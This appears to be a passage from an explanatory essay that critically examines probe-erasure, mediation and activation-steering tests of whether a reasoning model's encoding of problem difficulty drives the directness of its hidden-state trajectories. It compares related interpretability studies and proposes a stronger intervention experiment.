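The reasoning-trained model's stable coupling is weak evidence, because directness depends on distances in all 3,584 dimensions. A random direction holds on average 1/3,584 of the variance, or about 0.028 percent. Removing that share of a squared distance shortens the distance by about 0.014 percent. Directness divides one distance by the sum of many others, so even this small change mostly cancels, and the coupling would stay stable after erasing almost any single direction.

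The test rules out that the coupling is mainly movement along d̂. It can't show whether the model uses d̂, because it edits saved states without rerunning the model. If a small signal along d̂ caused an MLP to move the hidden state much further in other directions, the saved trajectory would still contain those movements after the projection.

The second test, iterative nullspace projection, repeats the procedure. The researcher fits a probe, removes its direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and continues until the cross-validated R² falls below 0.02. The results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were:

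| Domain | Rounds | Probe R² | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3 | 0.215 → 0.012 | 0.4829 → 0.4828 |
| Mathematics | 6 | 0.295 → 0.017 | 0.1734 → 0.1737 |

If the variance is spread evenly, three directions hold less than 0.1 percent of it, so the stable coupling is again unsurprising. But unlike the first test, this one shows in real data that directness can track difficulty even when a linear probe can recover almost nothing about difficulty from the hidden states.

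Gjølbye and colleagues say the procedure removes all linearly decodable information about difficulty. This slightly overstates what it does, because a probe fitted to a few hundred problems can miss a weak linear signal. The procedure also leaves nonlinear information in place. In the earlier example of eight problems arranged around a center, it would stop before removing anything.

### Does decoded difficulty account for the link?

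The third test is a mediation analysis, like the earlier one of strategy changes and expressions of doubt. It estimates how much of the link between difficulty and directness runs through the difficulty that a probe predicts from the prompt. Gjølbye and colleagues took the variance in length-corrected directness that the probe's predictions explain and divided it by the variance that true difficulty explains. On programming problems, the ratio was 0.171 (95 percent confidence interval 0.001 to 3.159).

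Suppose predicted difficulty accounts for 20 percent of the variation in true difficulty. If directness depends on true difficulty but not through the prediction, the prediction is only a rough proxy for true difficulty, and the ratio should be 0.2. If directness depends only on predicted difficulty, true difficulty is the proxy, and the ratio should be 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate of 0.171 is close to the first case, and the interval excludes the second but includes many cases where directness depends partly on each. The probe also measures the model's own encoding of difficulty imperfectly, which lowers the ratio even if directness depends on that encoding.

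On mathematics problems, the ratio was 5.048, with an interval from 0.750 to 371.387. The coupling there is only about 0.17, so true difficulty explains about 3 percent of the variance in directness. Dividing by such a small and uncertain number makes the ratio unstable.

The analysis also estimated the share of the link that runs through predicted difficulty at −38 percent for programming and −137 percent for mathematics. A negative share means that among equally difficult problems, those the probe rates as harder tend to have less direct trajectories. Gjølbye and colleagues take this as evidence against mediation but give no confidence intervals for the shares.

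### Steering the running model

Only the fourth test changed the model while it was working. At each token of the reasoning, the researchers added a multiple of d̂ to the hidden state at one layer:

h → h + ασd̂

Here σ is the standard deviation of the training data's hidden states along d̂, so α = 1 is a push of one standard deviation toward "harder". They tried nine strengths from −3 to +3 on programming problems. As controls, they used a random direction and a direction at right angles to d̂. The table shows the coupling at five of the nine strengths:

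| Strength α | Probe direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.420 | 0.351 | 0.441 |
| −1 | 0.382 | 0.418 | 0.408 |
| 0 | 0.526 | 0.372 | 0.324 |
| +1 | 0.458 | 0.380 | 0.336 |
| +3 | 0.355 | 0.318 | 0.451 |

None of the three directions produced a steady rise or fall. The average reasoning length also stayed within about 5 percent, at 38,000 to 41,000 tokens. These averages exceed the 32,768-token limit that Gjølbye and colleagues state for their generations, so the steering runs may have used a different limit.

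The row for α = 0 shows how noisy the measurements are. The formula adds nothing at that strength, so the three values come from the same condition. Yet they span 0.20, more than the full range for the probe direction (0.17). A straight line fitted to all nine values for the probe direction has a slope of −0.004 per standard deviation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.031 to +0.022. Across the range from −3 to +3, the data are therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.13.

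A more basic problem than noise is that this kind of steering might change directness without changing the coupling. Suppose length-corrected directness rises by 0.01 for each unit of difficulty that the model encodes along d̂. Three problems at 1, 2 and 3 units then have directness of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and steering every problem up by one unit changes these to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. In this example, d̂ completely controls directness, but the problems stay in the same order and the coupling is 1 before and after. Average directness would reveal the effect, but the reported outcomes are the coupling and the length.

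Steering also affects directness only indirectly. If v is the added vector, the step between two neighboring hidden states at the steered layer is

(hₜ₊₁ + v) − (hₜ + v) = hₜ₊₁ − hₜ

The steering vector cancels out of every step and out of the distance from start to end. For a fixed text, steering also can't change the computation in earlier layers. It can therefore change directness at the steered layer only by changing which tokens the model writes. At later layers, it can also change directness by altering the computation that follows the steered layer.

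The push may have been too weak for that. If d̂ holds an average share of the variance, one standard deviation along it is about 1/60 of a typical state's distance from the average state, and three standard deviations are about 5 percent. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering reasoning models along a confidence direction shortened their responses by 8.4 to 20.0 percent. Without a similar positive control, an effect that successful steering should produce, it is hard to tell whether the direction is irrelevant or the push was too weak.

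A related experiment by Gjølbye and colleagues had the same problem. They found directions for behaviors such as changing strategy in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, mapped them into the baseline's hidden states and steered the baseline along four of them. Steering had no consistent effect on coupling, accuracy, length or behavior. But even before steering, the mapped direction for strategy changes had a correlation of only 0.03 with how often the baseline changed strategy. The mapping had probably failed, so the experiment doesn't show whether these behaviors affect the trajectory.

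### What "oblique" means

In the appendix that reports the four tests, Gjølbye and colleagues call the probe direction "oblique" to the computation rather than aligned with it. They suggest that reasoning training independently produces the encoding of difficulty and the coupling. But reasoning training can't account for the whole encoding, because linear probes also decode difficulty from the baselines. The main text leaves the cause of the coupling open.

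The term comes from Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*. They studied networks whose output is a weighted sum of their internal activity:

z = w · x = ρ‖w‖‖x‖

Here x is the network's state, w is the vector of output weights, and ρ measures how closely the two point in the same direction. If the state has length 10 and the output must be 1, output weights of length 0.1 require ρ = 1, while weights of length 10 require only ρ = 0.01. The dynamics are aligned in the first case, because the network's largest movements produce the output, and oblique in the second, because a small component outside those movements produces it.

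Schuessler and colleagues trained an aligned network and an oblique network to produce a rotating signal, and both learned the task. In the aligned network, the two main directions of variation were enough to reconstruct the output with an R² of 0.99. In the oblique network, the same reconstruction had an R² of 0.005, and it took eight directions to exceed 0.9. An oblique direction in this original sense can therefore be essential to the network's output.

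They also gave the networks a single brief push. A push along the output weights disturbed the oblique network's output strongly at first, but the output soon returned to its normal course. A push along the main directions of variation had a lasting effect. So a direction can have a function even if pushing along it has no lasting effect. The comparison with a language model is loose, because Gjølbye and colleagues steered a transformer at every token. They also don't report how closely d̂ matches the main directions of variation, so it is unclear whether d̂ is oblique in the original sense.

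### Reading a property and changing it

Probe directions often make poor steering directions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests seven ways to turn a probe for correct answers into a steering method, including the probe's weights, the difference between averages and three trained adapters. None consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions, although the evaluations were small. A failed attempt to steer along a difficulty probe is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use difficulty.

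Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, examined a similar gap in eight language models. The models read engineering sketches as text and had to name the relation between two parts, such as parallel or tangent. The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, which weights the eight relations equally and is about 0.125 for random guessing. Linear probes scored 0.683 to 0.725, but the models' own answers scored 0.028 to 0.344.

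Steering did not close the gap. In three of the models, Liang and colleagues added the average difference between "no constraint" and "parallel" to the hidden states. At the highest strength, up to 7.0 percent of answers changed to "parallel", compared with up to 8.2 percent for random directions. But fine-tuning the same models on only 400 labeled pairs raised their scores from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. Fine-tuning can alter the hidden states as well as how the model uses them, so this improvement doesn't prove that the models already had the information in a usable form. It does show that a broader change to the model can work even when steering along one direction fails.

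The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models with function vectors. A function vector is the average difference between hidden states with and without worked examples of a task in the prompt. Adding it can make a model do the task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples. Nadaf also used the logit lens, which passes an intermediate hidden state through the model's own output step, to check whether the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

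Among 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the logit lens failed in 10, and the reverse happened in 3. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering produced the right capital 88 percent of the time, while the lens decoded it at most 5.6 percent of the time. An MLP probe recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, which Nadaf interprets as nonlinear encoding. But the logit lens is a fixed readout, and a trained linear probe, which Nadaf doesn't report, might also have recovered the answers. The MLP probe's failure in the other five cases doesn't show that the information was absent, because on past tenses in one Mistral model the probe never recovered the answer, even though the logit lens always did.

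Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a much closer relation between the logit lens and steering. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the lens's accuracy correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the strength of the steering effect in five models. The two studies may differ because Billa steered toward a particular answer, whereas Nadaf steered toward a task that later layers had to carry out.

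Billa's results also show that a high probe score at a layer doesn't mean steering there will work. A trained linear probe was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer of one model, but steering at the early layers had no effect. Gjølbye and colleagues took their direction from the layer and position with the best probe score, which may not be where steering works best.

### A more decisive test

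A better experiment would remove the differences between easy and hard problems while the model is running. Instead of adding the same amount to every hidden state, researchers could set the position along d̂ to the same value for all problems:

h → h + (m − d̂ · h) d̂

Here m is the average position along d̂ at that layer and stage of the solution. If the coupling depends on this direction, erasing it should weaken the coupling. Researchers could also swap the positions of easy and hard problems along d̂, which should weaken the coupling further or reverse it. They would need to do this at many layers, because a later layer could recompute the difficulty from the prompt.

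The intervention should also cover more than one direction, since iterative erasure had to remove three directions to eliminate most of the linear signal in programming and six in mathematics. *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace* (2026) shows that steering within a set of directions can change a model's reasoning. On a set of logic problems, the steering shortened incorrect chains of thought by about ten steps on average and lengthened correct ones by about two.

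To check whether the intervention had worked, researchers could use a positive control, such as asking the model to rate each problem's difficulty and checking that the ratings of easy and hard problems moved closer together. They could then measure directness while the model writes freely, which would capture the total effect. They could also measure it while feeding the model the same text with and without the intervention, which would isolate the effect on its internal computation.

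In the steering experiment, the coupling varied between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so detecting a change of 0.1 between two conditions with 80 percent probability would take about six runs per condition. If the positive control succeeded and the coupling still didn't change, that would be good evidence that the coupling doesn't depend on the linear encoding of difficulty, though a nonlinear encoding could still produce it.
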